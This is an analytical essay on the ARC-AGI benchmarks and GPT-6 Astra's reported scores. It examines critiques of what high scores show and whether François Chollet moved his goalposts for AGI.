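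According to TNW, OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The organisers pointed out that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, unlike most of the real world. They said they had made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Their praise and caution are consistent with Chollet's statement at launch that rapid improvement would be real progress, and with his argument that solving the games was necessary for AGI.

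But ARC Prize also helped OpenAI promote the model. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested" and a step change in performance. Kamradt doesn't call Astra AGI in that quotation, but readers who saw it next to OpenAI's claims could easily have thought he was supporting them.

Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five numbers had changed after publication, TNW reports. These were OpenAI's own figures, not ARC Prize's. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score of a competing Anthropic model on the mathematics test FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI said that evaluations normally vary by a few percentage points. Not every change favoured Astra, and a researcher at Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often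 shift in the last hours before a launch.

A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but TNW found 99.99% in the published post. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI seems to have replaced one genuine result with a slightly better one. The difference is less than the score for one of the 55 games. Chollet also posted the Standard score as 66%, although the official table has 62.7%.

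### ARC Prize 2026 and a fourth version

Astra could not win the 2026 contest, because entrants have to publish their solutions. ARC Prize offered $2 million in total. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* sets aside $850,000 for the new games. Of that, $700,000 is for the first eligible program to score 100%, so even Astra's 99.9% would fall short. The contest also has a final round of ARC-AGI-2, and this time the organisers guaranteed that the best team would receive that round's grand prize.

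ARC Prize (2026) added two mid-contest prizes to ARC-AGI-3 for the best open solutions. Tufa Labs took first place in the first, a $37,500 award for work up to 30 June. Its entry, The Duck, is a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code, much like the Duke harness.

Tufa had also won a trial contest in August 2025 with a very different program, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and used this to explore more efficiently than random play. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, more than any commercial model scored on the semi-private set until Opus 5. The games were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that a program could score some points by informed trial and error without understanding much.

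ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In its testing policy, it promises a new version roughly every year, partly because each test of a commercial model sends hidden tasks to a company's machines. The organisers have not said what form the next version will take, but they wrote in September that they were exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors. Both would be difficult to test with games that have a fixed goal, and most members of the public could do neither in a few minutes.

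## Whether a high score shows the ability the puzzles were built to detect

By September 2026, systems built on language models had scored above 90% on all three versions of ARC-AGI. These scores are evidence against Chollet's view of language models only if achieving them requires the ability to learn unfamiliar rules. The low scores of earlier models supported his view only if those models lacked this ability and weren't just having trouble reading or drawing the grids. Critics have questioned both assumptions.

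### Trying rules until one fits

Pfister and Jud argued in January 2025 that o3 had scored 87.5% without intelligence. They pointed out that every puzzle's rule combines operations from a small, fixed set, such as mirroring a grid or recolouring a shape, and that a solver can check a rule on the demonstrations before it answers. A program can therefore try huge numbers of combinations and submit one that fits.

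Pfister and Jud say most problems in the physical world and human life differ from ARC puzzles. People usually have to decide what kind of problem they face before they can look for the best solution. Someone planning a trip, for example, might first decide that the problem is to minimise cost, then compare routes. An ARC puzzle leaves out that first step, which they consider the harder one, because the solver already knows that the answer is a rule for changing grids. Most problems also don't allow many attempts. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver who guesses wrong may cause an accident. A robot can rehearse in a simulation, but only if its designers already know enough about the situation to build one.

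This is a fair description of the puzzles, many of which blind search could already solve in the 2020 contest, but it is less convincing as a description of o3. Pfister and Jud relied on Chollet's guess that o3 had searched an enormous number of paths. But at its lower setting, o3 scored 75.7% with six samples of about 56,000 tokens each. If it spent only 100 tokens on each candidate rule, it could have tried about 3,400 rules per puzzle, whereas ARC Prize's estimate for GPT-4o implies that GPT-4o would have needed millions of programs to score as well. o3 must have been good at choosing which rules to try. In 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 84% at low effort for two cents a task, which makes a massive search even less plausible.

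AlexNot, a program with no neural network, gives a better idea of what search can do without a language model. It searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations by repeatedly changing its candidates and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on core knowledge, suggest which changes to try. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report that AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (13.33%). It used 30 seconds of processor time per task, which cost $0.000035. That score would narrowly have won third place in the 2025 contest, though the contest used private tasks. Combined with NVARC's winning program, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with NVARC's official score of 24.03% alone.

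So search can still solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, even though the organisers removed every evaluation puzzle that the 2020 entries had solved. But AlexNot failed on 104 of the 120 public tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solved about 95% of them. Search through hand-written operations doesn't explain that score, at least on AlexNot's tiny budget.

Case and Danger take their result as evidence that a purely symbolic program can have some fluid intelligence, but Pfister and Jud could take it as evidence that the puzzles don't require any. The score can't settle this, because it doesn't show how much of the work Case and Danger did themselves when they wrote the pattern-matchers. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) makes a more moderate claim about such programs, that search can compensate for weak learned knowledge.

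Vahdati and colleagues similarly argue that language models' progress on ARC has come from scaling and search, whereas human intelligence depends on compression, which means finding a compact idea that explains many cases. Part of their evidence is the low scores on ARC-AGI-2, which later models have far exceeded. Compression is also an odd way to distinguish human intelligence from language models, because AlexNot was designed to compress and solves far fewer puzzles than the models they criticise. The small network CompressARC also compresses. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) explains that a full search for the shortest program would take too long. CompressARC instead fills in the blanks of a template program, partly by the same gradual adjustment used to train neural networks, which makes it hard to separate search from learning.

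Pfister and Jud wanted to replace ARC with a test in which a system has to pursue goals in simulated worlds it has never seen. In one world it might control a robot that builds a shelter on Mars, and in another it might have to produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. They only outlined this test. ARC-AGI-3 partly resembles it, because the player has to discover the goal and can't test an idea without using a move. Its games have no demonstrations to check a rule against, so Pfister and Jud's argument doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's scores on them. The argument still applies to the first two versions, where a high score is good evidence that a system can find a rule when it can check its guesses, but weak evidence that it can solve problems where a wrong guess sets it back.

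### Correct grids from unintended rules

A system might also get the right grid for the wrong reason. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for this using ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format, each built around one of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 of these tasks to three reasoning models and asked for both the output grid and the rule in words. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different one that fitted the demonstrations, or wrong. They judged rules that people had written in an earlier study the same way.

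In one puzzle, the correct output is the colour in the middle of the input. Language models receive each colour as a digit, and Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least common digits, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer by coincidence. The digits are arbitrary labels, so a person looking at the colours would have no reason to put them in numerical order.

The table gives the results when the models received the grids as text and could run Python code. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.

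| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people, or 9% excluding the unclear human rules. This is a real difference, but most of o3's success did not depend on shortcuts. If only correct grids with the intended rule counted, o3 would score 55%, and people would score between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of their unclear rules matched the intended one.

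o3's incorrect grids also suggest that many shortcuts fail on these puzzles. Its grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. A model that relied on shortcuts alone would therefore have trouble getting a very high score on these tasks. This may not hold for the original ARC puzzles, although Beger and colleagues think those might be more resistant to shortcuts because they are more varied.

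The study depends on the models' own accounts of what they did. Beger and colleagues found that the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases they checked, so the accounts were probably fairly accurate. Classifying the rules took judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time. The models date from 2025, and nobody has published the same analysis for the much stronger models of 2026.

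### Using the same rule in other ways

Someone who has learned a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. Mitchell's group tested this in *PotARCin*. For the falling-cells puzzle, a model would have to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- say which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a new pair;
- repair a faulty pair, such as one with a red cell hanging in mid-air;
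- start from an output grid and give an input that could have produced it.

Three leading commercial models solved 84% to 89% of the 400 public training tasks in the usual way, but no model passed all five extra tests on more than 58% of the tasks. On 50 new puzzles, the five models tested passed all five extra tests on 1% to 8% of the puzzles.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a solver with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort. Ordinary people did not take the extra tests, so we don't know how far their scores would have dropped. Still, models that passed once often could not do so reliably. GPT-5.4 failed at least one of ten further rounds on 15 of 20 tasks where it had previously passed everything.

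*PotARCin* also reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program, its wrong answers on the other tests agreed with that program only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, since a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program, but the result does show that the models made mistakes on puzzles whose rule they could write down exactly.

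Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found similar unreliability with a simpler method. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the ConceptARC concepts and gave each one ten test inputs. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tried, solved at least one input on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Careless mistakes could account for much of that gap, since a solver that knew every rule and drew 90% of its grids correctly would get all ten right on only 35% of the puzzles. But Qwen solved only 63% of the individual grids, which is low for a solver that knows the rules and makes only careless mistakes. ARC puzzles usually have a single test input, so the standard score can't distinguish a model that has learned the rule from one that produces the right grid only some of the time.

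Mondorf and colleagues found evidence on the other side when they examined Qwen's internal state after it had read the demonstrations. They compared pairs of puzzles that used the same operation, such as recolouring, with puzzles that used a different one. In the model's middle layers, the states for the two puzzles with the same operation were closer together 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model's internal state evidently represented the operation in some general way, although they did not show that the model used this representation to produce its answers.

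These studies suggest that models can infer many of the intended rules but use them less reliably than the high scores imply. Inferring a rule is still more than retrieving a stored answer, unless the models were trained on very similar puzzles.

### Practice on ARC puzzles

There is good evidence that the models had been trained on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3, in its reasoning, matched the digits in its prompt to the correct ARC colours, even though the prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours. *PotARCin* says that Claude Opus 4.6, like o3, was reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1 training data, and suggests that other leading models were probably exposed to it too. Using this data didn't break any rules, but it makes the scores harder to interpret.

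Beger and colleagues tried to measure the effect by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". The puzzles stayed the same, and the symbols should not matter to a solver that learns each rule from scratch. They tested GPT-5.2 twice on each public evaluation set, with one attempt per task.

| Benchmark | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
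| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The scores fell by about 14 points on the first version and eight on the second. Beger and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, think GPT-5.2 had become too used to the digits through training on ARC tasks. This is probably part of the explanation, but a model might also find rows of punctuation marks harder to read for reasons unrelated to ARC.

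Testing models on new puzzles is another way to look for the effects of practice. Mondorf and colleagues report that the eight language models they tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC tasks, which have been public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones. The new puzzles may be harder, so practice may not account for the whole difference. They also found that extra examples greatly improved the score of a small network trained from scratch. With three demonstrations for each new puzzle, the network got all ten test inputs right on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 demonstrations, it did so on 58% and beat all eight language models. In Chollet's formula, that higher score would count for less because the network needed eight times as much experience.

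Practice on the format explains some of the scores but probably not most of them, since GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score when symbols replaced the digits. Models can still benefit from having seen similar rules when the puzzles use symbols, however, and nobody outside the companies can measure that benefit without the training data. The scores are better evidence that models can apply and recombine what they have practised than that they can learn from a few examples as efficiently as people do.

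### Trouble reading and drawing the grids

Patel suggested in 2024 that language models might fail at ARC because they couldn't see the puzzles properly. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with models that read images. They had a model describe each picture separately, so that the descriptions could not give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle using both the descriptions and the pictures. On Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles with smaller grids, GPT-4o scored 20% this way, compared with 8% when it was given the whole puzzle at once.

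They also examined 50 of the Mini-ARC tasks and put each failure down to the earliest mistake they could find.

| Result | Pictures only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 13 |
| Mistake in seeing the grids | 39 | 24 |
| Mistake in reasoning | 5 | 13 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that about 80% of failures across their datasets came from perception. But a model that misreads the grid may also be unable to find the rule, and their method would count only the misreading. In the table, the descriptions reduced GPT-4o's perception mistakes by 15 tasks, but correct answers rose by only seven and reasoning mistakes rose by eight, so about half the time better perception only exposed a reasoning problem.

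Other studies also found that models of that period read images of grids badly. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got the size of small grids right about half the time and copied none of them into text correctly. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that models given a 20-by-20 grid as an image often confused a cell with its neighbours, and that replacing text with images lowered their scores. Beger and colleagues found the same with o3, which solved 75.6% of the ConceptARC tasks from text and 29.2% from images. With images, it gave the intended rule on 40% of the tasks, so it understood some of the puzzles it failed to solve.

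This matters less for the official ARC scores, because ARC Prize gives models the grids as text. Chollet told Patel that models could parse this text once they had trained on some ARC tasks. Jack Cole's system supports that claim, because even a small model could read and write grids well after enough training. But GPT-4o hadn't had that training, so its 5% score may not have been purely a failure of reasoning. It also did far better when Ryan Greenblatt had it write programs, which can draw a grid without the model producing every cell.

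Drawing seems to be a problem for later models too. In ConceptARC's counting tasks, where the answer is often a short row of cells, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. In tasks on cleaning up a pattern, which require the solver to reproduce almost the whole grid, o3 scored 46.7% and people scored 89%. Mondorf and colleagues made the answers to counting tasks harder to draw by having the solver add bars or stripes to the original grid, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 33%. These are different models and puzzles, but the results suggest that producing a complicated grid is difficult even when the idea is simple.

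Grid size has much less effect on people. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They found no relation between output grid size and success on the evaluation tasks, and only slightly lower success with larger grids on the training tasks.

Errors in drawing the output grid can't explain most of o3's mistakes on text inputs, however. Only about 9% of its incorrect ConceptARC grids came with the intended rule, compared with 30% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the other failures might have begun with a misread grid, so errors in reading and drawing grids together may account for more than these percentages.

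*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) makes the same argument about the games in ARC-AGI-3, where it argues that perception, not planning, is the main bottleneck. In the game LS20, for example, stepping on a switch changes an icon on the far side of the screen, and a model that misses the change will plan badly however well it reasons. Astra nearly finished the benchmark from text, so the text format doesn't rule out a high score, but it may have lowered the scores of weaker models.

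The early failures are therefore weaker evidence for Chollet's view than they first appeared. They showed that language models could not reliably solve unfamiliar puzzles when they had to answer directly, but the models may still have been able to infer the rules.

### What people score on ARC-AGI-1

In 2024, Chollet and Knoop used 85% as the human level. This roughly matched people's scores on a few of the easier training tasks but was too high for the public evaluation tasks. LeGris and colleagues tested about ten people on each of the 800 public tasks, allowing up to three attempts.

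| Attempts allowed | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

The current rules allow two attempts, so 60.2% is the fairest human average to compare with a model's score on the public evaluation tasks. Quite a few people left before finishing. If they had failed every remaining evaluation task, the three-attempt average would have been 55.9%, and if they had solved them all, it would have been 68.9%, still well below 85%.

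These averages may underestimate what people can do when they try. The participants were online workers who were paid $10 plus a possible $1 bonus. Of those who saw evaluation tasks, about a sixth solved none and about a third solved every one they tried. All but 10 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person, so nearly all the puzzles are within human ability, even if the average person gets many of them wrong. Nobody has measured a comparable average on the private tasks, where the 85% threshold applied.

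If the average person scores 60.2% on the public evaluation tasks, the combined system of Akyürek and colleagues had already reached that level before o3, though it did much worse on the semi-private tasks.

A lower human average also changes how we should interpret a score in the sixties. We would accept that a person who solved 60% of these puzzles could learn a new rule from a few examples. GPT-5.2 averaged 65% on the same evaluation tasks with one attempt, even when symbols replaced the familiar digits, while people averaged 47.8% on their first attempt. The remaining reason to treat the model's score differently is that it had probably seen many ARC puzzles before, and most of the people had not.

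## Whether Chollet reinterpreted the results or revised his criterion

Suppose a coach says that a runner will never cover 100 metres in eleven seconds, and then she does. If he says she had a strong tailwind, he is reinterpreting the result, because he keeps the eleven-second standard but disputes what this run shows. If he says the real test is ten and a half seconds, he is revising his criterion, because he changed the standard after seeing the result. If he says he was wrong about her, he is conceding.

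Whether Chollet reinterpreted the results or revised his criterion depends on what he said before the results came out. He can reasonably attribute a high score to something other than general intelligence if he had warned that scores achieved that way wouldn't count. He can also reasonably do so if he now predicts that the model will score lower without that advantage, because the prediction can be tested. Revising the criterion can be reasonable too, since the original may have been a bad one, but he should admit that he changed it.

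Chollet conceded that o3 could adapt to new tasks, and he reinterpreted its success as support for his own theory. He hardly changed his definition of general intelligence, but he did revise his criterion to some extent. Within three weeks of o3's score, he was describing a pass on ARC-AGI-1 as a much smaller achievement than he had before, and he didn't present this as a change of mind.

| Question | Before o3 | After o3 | What changed |
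|---|---|---|---|
| Can language models adapt to new tasks? | No, they retrieve stored programs | o3 can | Concession |
| Will scaling lead to AGI? | No | No | Same answer, but a narrower meaning of "scaling" |
| Is a system that solves ARC-AGI-1 an AGI? | Not necessarily | No, o3 isn't | Nothing |
| What does solving it show? | That we are "quite possibly" on track for AGI | That the system has more than zero fluid intelligence | Partial revision |
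| Does practice on similar puzzles spoil a score? | Yes, if there are millions of them | He noted o3's practice and praised the result | He didn't use the exclusion |
| What is general intelligence? | Mastering any skill quickly from little data | Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently | Almost nothing |
| How will we know AGI has arrived? | He gave Patel no test | Nobody will be able to make tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | New test |

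### What he conceded

In June 2024, Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw a "critical mass" of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new. In December he wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. This was the ability he had named in June, although one benchmark may not amount to a critical mass of cases.

Chollet labelled o3 "tuned" but still called its result a breakthrough. He could easily have avoided this admission by assuming that the model had found a template in its training data, which is how he had explained away Patel's example of Gemini translating a rare language. He could also have withheld judgement until someone tested a version that hadn't trained on ARC tasks.

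Chollet's acceptance of o3's success is good evidence that he wasn't just protecting his theory. But he didn't have to give up much to accept it, because he believed that o3 searched for programs, which is what he had been telling researchers to build. The Gemini example was a harder test of his open-mindedness because it didn't fit his theory, and he handled it worse.

Chollet didn't retract every claim that o3 had put in doubt. In June he had called language models "an off-ramp on the path to AGI" that took money and attention away from better ideas. He had also said that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly by keeping its research secret and partly by starting the rush into language models. OpenAI then built what he called a genuine breakthrough on top of a language model. He could reply that AGI would be closer still if researchers had tried more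 varied approaches, but nobody can check that. Nobody who believed the June remark would have expected the first big success on his puzzles to come from OpenAI. In his December post for ARC Prize, he didn't mention the off-ramp claim or make the concession he owed readers on this point.

### What he meant by scaling

Chollet continued to say that scaling wasn't enough. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his argument that the era of simply making models bigger is over, and that the field is moving towards systems that can adapt to new problems. He attributes most of deep learning's successes in the 2010s to falling computing costs, and says this led people to expect that further scaling would produce general intelligence.

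However, Chollet's claim had become narrower. In June he said that AGI would not come from scaling up "deep learning", a term that covers almost any large neural network, including one that improves by reinforcement learning. o3 challenges that claim, but not his December claim that AGI would not come from training a bigger version of the same architecture on more data.

Chollet may have meant the narrow claim all along. Elsewhere in the June interview he described scaling as enlarging a memory, for which "all you need is more data". The interview supports both readings, so critics and defenders are both being selective if they quote only the sentence that suits them.

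The treatment of o1 is harder to defend. In September 2024, the organisers counted its failure as evidence for their view. In December, after o3 had scored well, Chollet credited the whole o series with fixing the main limitation of language models. If both failure and success by reasoning models support the theory, these results didn't put it at much risk. This criticism is weakened somewhat because the organisers had already granted in September that working in steps gave o1 some real ability to generalise, and because Chollet may not have written their statements. There is therefore a stronger case that the organisation revised its criterion than that Chollet revised his.

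Chollet's reading of o3 included claims that could turn out false. DeepSeek's R1-Zero soon cast doubt on his guess that o3 relied on reasoning labelled by human experts. Costs fell as he had forecast, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released did badly on ARC-AGI-2. These developments bore on his account of how o3 worked and what it couldn't yet do, but they didn't test his claim about scaling. In the December post, he doesn't say what result would show that scaling was enough.

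Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another critic of scaling, reacted to GPT-6 Astra in much the same way. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit rules and facts that a program can manipulate. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra wrote such models while playing ARC-AGI-3. But a believer in scaling could feel just as vindicated, because a language model had apparently learned to write such models through training. Marcus admits he doesn't know much about how Astra works, so he can't rule this out.

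Marcus also made a forecast, which is more useful than his claim of vindication because people can test it by using the model. He suspects that Astra will have a lot of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks and do best where answers can be checked.

### What solving the first version would show

The best evidence for a revision is a short post that Chollet wrote on 6 January 2025. In the post, quoted by Willison, Chollet said that people didn't appreciate how simple ARC-AGI-1 was, and called it "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". He said that a system that failed it had almost no ability to adapt and one that passed had some, but that passing showed little about how intelligent the system was or how close it had come to a human being.

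Chollet and the organisers had earlier made a pass sound like a bigger achievement than "more than zero". In June he told Patel that a proper solution would probably be a huge milestone and an entirely new way to develop software, in which people would show a computer the output they wanted and let it work out the program. In 2019 he had suggested that a human-level solver could handle a wide range of tasks that call for human-like fluid intelligence. The organisers had said a solution was on the critical path to AGI and offered half a million dollars for one.

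The statements don't strictly contradict each other. A system with a little fluid intelligence could be on track for AGI, and a small first step could still be a milestone. Chollet's conditions in June also included that the solver had learned only core knowledge, which o3 may not have met. But he didn't cite that condition in January. He described the test itself as minimal, which would apply to any system that passed it.

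The new description also fits badly with how the organisers had used the scores. They had treated the slow rise from about 20% to 34% as a measure of how little the field was progressing. If the puzzles could only separate zero from more than zero, a score of 20% on hidden tasks already needed explaining. The organisers' explanation was that blind search could solve many of the puzzles, but this was an unintended flaw in the test.

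o3's results in December gave Chollet a good reason to think less of the benchmark. The model scored 87.5% but still failed puzzles that most people find easy, so a high score evidently required less than he had hoped. He had warned in 2019 that nobody had shown what a score would predict outside the test. He could reasonably have written that he used to expect more from a pass. Instead, he said that people didn't appreciate how simple the test was, which blamed his readers for a misunderstanding he had helped to cause.

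Chollet's statement that o3 was not AGI is less open to dispute, because he had said in June that a system that solved the benchmark might not be AGI. But no one got him to say exactly what would change his view of the whole question. Near the end of the interview, Patel imagined people getting large models to solve the public puzzles by prompting and asked, "Would that update your views on AGI?" Neither Knoop nor Chollet answered the question. Knoop said the contest would go on until someone published a working solution, and Chollet agreed and talked about the importance of sharing results.

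### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI

Chollet wrote in the December post that AGI would be here when it became impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". If this replaced an earlier criterion on the day a model met that criterion, Chollet would clearly have moved the goalposts.

The closest Chollet came to stating the full test in the June interview was to suggest that anyone who suspected models of having memorised the public tasks should write new ones, make them original and "very obvious for humans", and see how GPT-4 or GPT-5 did. He didn't say what it would mean if people could no longer write such tasks. He may have stated the full test somewhere else before December 2024. If so, he didn't invent it in response to o3.

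Even without an earlier date, the case for a revision is weak. Patel's 80% was about whether AI was on track for AGI, and the December test is about whether AGI has arrived. A person can consistently believe that AI is on track for AGI but hasn't reached it.

The test also follows from the definition he had already given. He told Patel that general intelligence was the ability to quickly master any problem using very little data. In September 2026, ARC Prize defined AGI in almost the same way, as the ability to learn anything a person can learn, just as efficiently. If a machine could do that, nobody could find a task that people learn easily and the machine does not. So the definition he gave Patel in June already implied that such tasks would disappear once AGI existed.

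The reverse doesn't follow, and Chollet's wording leaves this out. Designers can only test the public on tasks that take minutes or hours, but people also learn to be nurses and carpenters over several years. A machine might master every short puzzle anyone could devise and still be unable to learn a trade. Taken literally, the December test would therefore be met sooner than his own definition of AGI, which suggests he didn't choose it to put off declaring AGI for as long as possible.

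In another respect, the criterion is too strict. A designer can study a model's mistakes and build tasks around them, and any machine that works differently from a brain will probably have some odd weakness to exploit. People have such weaknesses too. It is easy to design a task that is trivial for a computer and very hard for a person, such as multiplying two twenty-digit numbers in a second, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

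Outsiders also can't check whether designing a good task has become impossible. o3 passed 80% on a known date, but a designer who can't think of a good task for a year hasn't shown that none exists. Critics are right that this test makes it much harder to prove Chollet wrong than a numerical threshold would. The 80% threshold came from Patel, however, and was never Chollet's test for AGI.

The test can also be applied gradually, by measuring how long each set of puzzles lasted before some system scored above 85%. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if we accept Astra's 99.9%, but has not yet been beaten if we accept only the 62.7% from the Standard harness. Part of the speed-up must come from greater attention to the benchmark, since hardly anyone worked on the first version before the 2024 prize and every large laboratory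 now reports its ARC scores. But if it keeps getting harder to make puzzles that last more than a few months, Chollet's own test implies that AGI is getting close.

### His forecasts

Forecasts are a useful check, because someone who only explains results away has no reason to change their forecasts. In June 2024 Chollet gave no date for AGI, but he predicted there would be more software engineers in five years. Knoop expected the puzzles to take years to solve.

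After o3, Chollet wrote that people should plan for abilities like o3's to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline". He was comparing the cost of o3 with paying a person to solve puzzles, so this doesn't contradict his forecast about software engineers, which runs until 2029, but his tone was noticeably different from six months earlier.

His forecast for ARC-AGI-3 was more precise. In a February 2026 post, written before the games came out and later quoted in a Hacker News thread on Astra's score, he expected models to saturate them in about a year. He wrote that scores with a minimal harness were very poor but would rise fast if the big laboratories directly targeted the benchmark, as he said they had done with ARC-AGI-2. In September, in remarks quoted in the same thread, he recalled this forecast and said that Astra's progress had come "about 2x faster than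 I anticipated". He thought the speed would surprise a lot of people and challenge opinions they had formed from older models.

The February post shows that Chollet didn't make up the forecast afterwards to look candid. In it, he also said that a rapid rise in scores might come from companies targeting the games. After Astra, he could have attributed the whole rise to targeting, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the company practised on similar games, but he said that he had underestimated the pace.

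The miss wasn't large. One commenter in the thread objected that six months is not very different from a year and that real surprises are usually off by a factor of ten. The result apparently still changed Chollet's view of AGI, though being wrong by a factor of two about one benchmark wouldn't normally move someone's view very far. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of a report by The Decoder, says that he brought his AGI forecast forward after seeing the result. The article gives neither the old date nor the new one, so we don't know how large the change was.

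The scores changed what Chollet expected, at least about the speed of progress, but they don't seem to have changed his view of scaling. This is consistent if he believes that companies are adding new ideas faster than he expected. We would also see this if his claim about scaling had become too flexible for any score to count against it, and we can't tell from his forecasts which explanation is right.

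### The charge of moving the goalposts

Patel made a version of this charge before any model had a high score on the benchmark. He complained to Chollet that when language models handled something new, "you just call it interpolation", meaning that Chollet would say the model had only filled in gaps between things it already knew. He also imagined a world in which AI had replaced every programmer and people still said it could do only memorised tasks. Chollet answered that interpolation couldn't handle every kind of novelty, because if it could, language models would already be AGI. Both agreed that the models of 2024 weren't AGI, so the answer was reasonable, but it gave Patel no way to tell whether a model had interpolated or adapted in a particular case.

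In September 2026 the charge of moving the goalposts was about the benchmark itself. A user called intenex argued that a system is effectively AGI if it passes the most famous test of progress towards AGI after the organisers have made the test harder several times. Another user pointed out that the series was already on its third version and would surely have a fourth, and sarcastically suggested that everyone avoid the phrase "moving the goalposts" so that no one felt talked down to. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a related claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who did not mention goalposts but said that people will probably later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

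intenex's own wording contains part of the answer. A test of progress towards something can have a top score that lies well short of it, as a beginners' language exam does. Brockman's remark is a forecast of what people will say in a couple of years, and it doesn't supply a criterion that Chollet could have broken.

The main defence is that the organisers had planned the new versions before they knew the scores. Chollet told Patel about a second version six months before o3. His reasons were that some tasks were too similar to each other, others might resemble puzzles online, and the public ones were on GitHub, where language models trained on them. None of these reasons depended on a model doing well. In the December post he added that work had begun on a third version that would abandon the 2019 format completely. ARC Prize was therefore already developing the games before it released ARC-AGI-2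 and before it had seen anyone solve it.

ARC Prize also says that it wants to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and that its benchmarks have to advance as AI does. That is a sensible purpose for a research tool, because researchers can't learn what to work on from a test that every model passes. But it means that no version can be the last while any gap remains. Since the organisers chose the puzzles because current models fail them, they can't also treat each new failure as further evidence that scaling is the wrong approach.

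One user in the Hacker News thread agreed that ARC-AGI never promised that saturation would mean AGI, and said its purpose was to find things people do well and AI does badly so that companies would work on them. But the user disagreed with the organisers that solving the puzzles took new ideas, and said companies had simply used ten times the parameters and ten times the test-time compute. The user gave no source for those figures, and GPT-4.5's poor results count against the claim about parameters. Still, someone could defend the new versions of the benchmark while thinking the organisers were wrong about why AI systems came to do well on the old ones.

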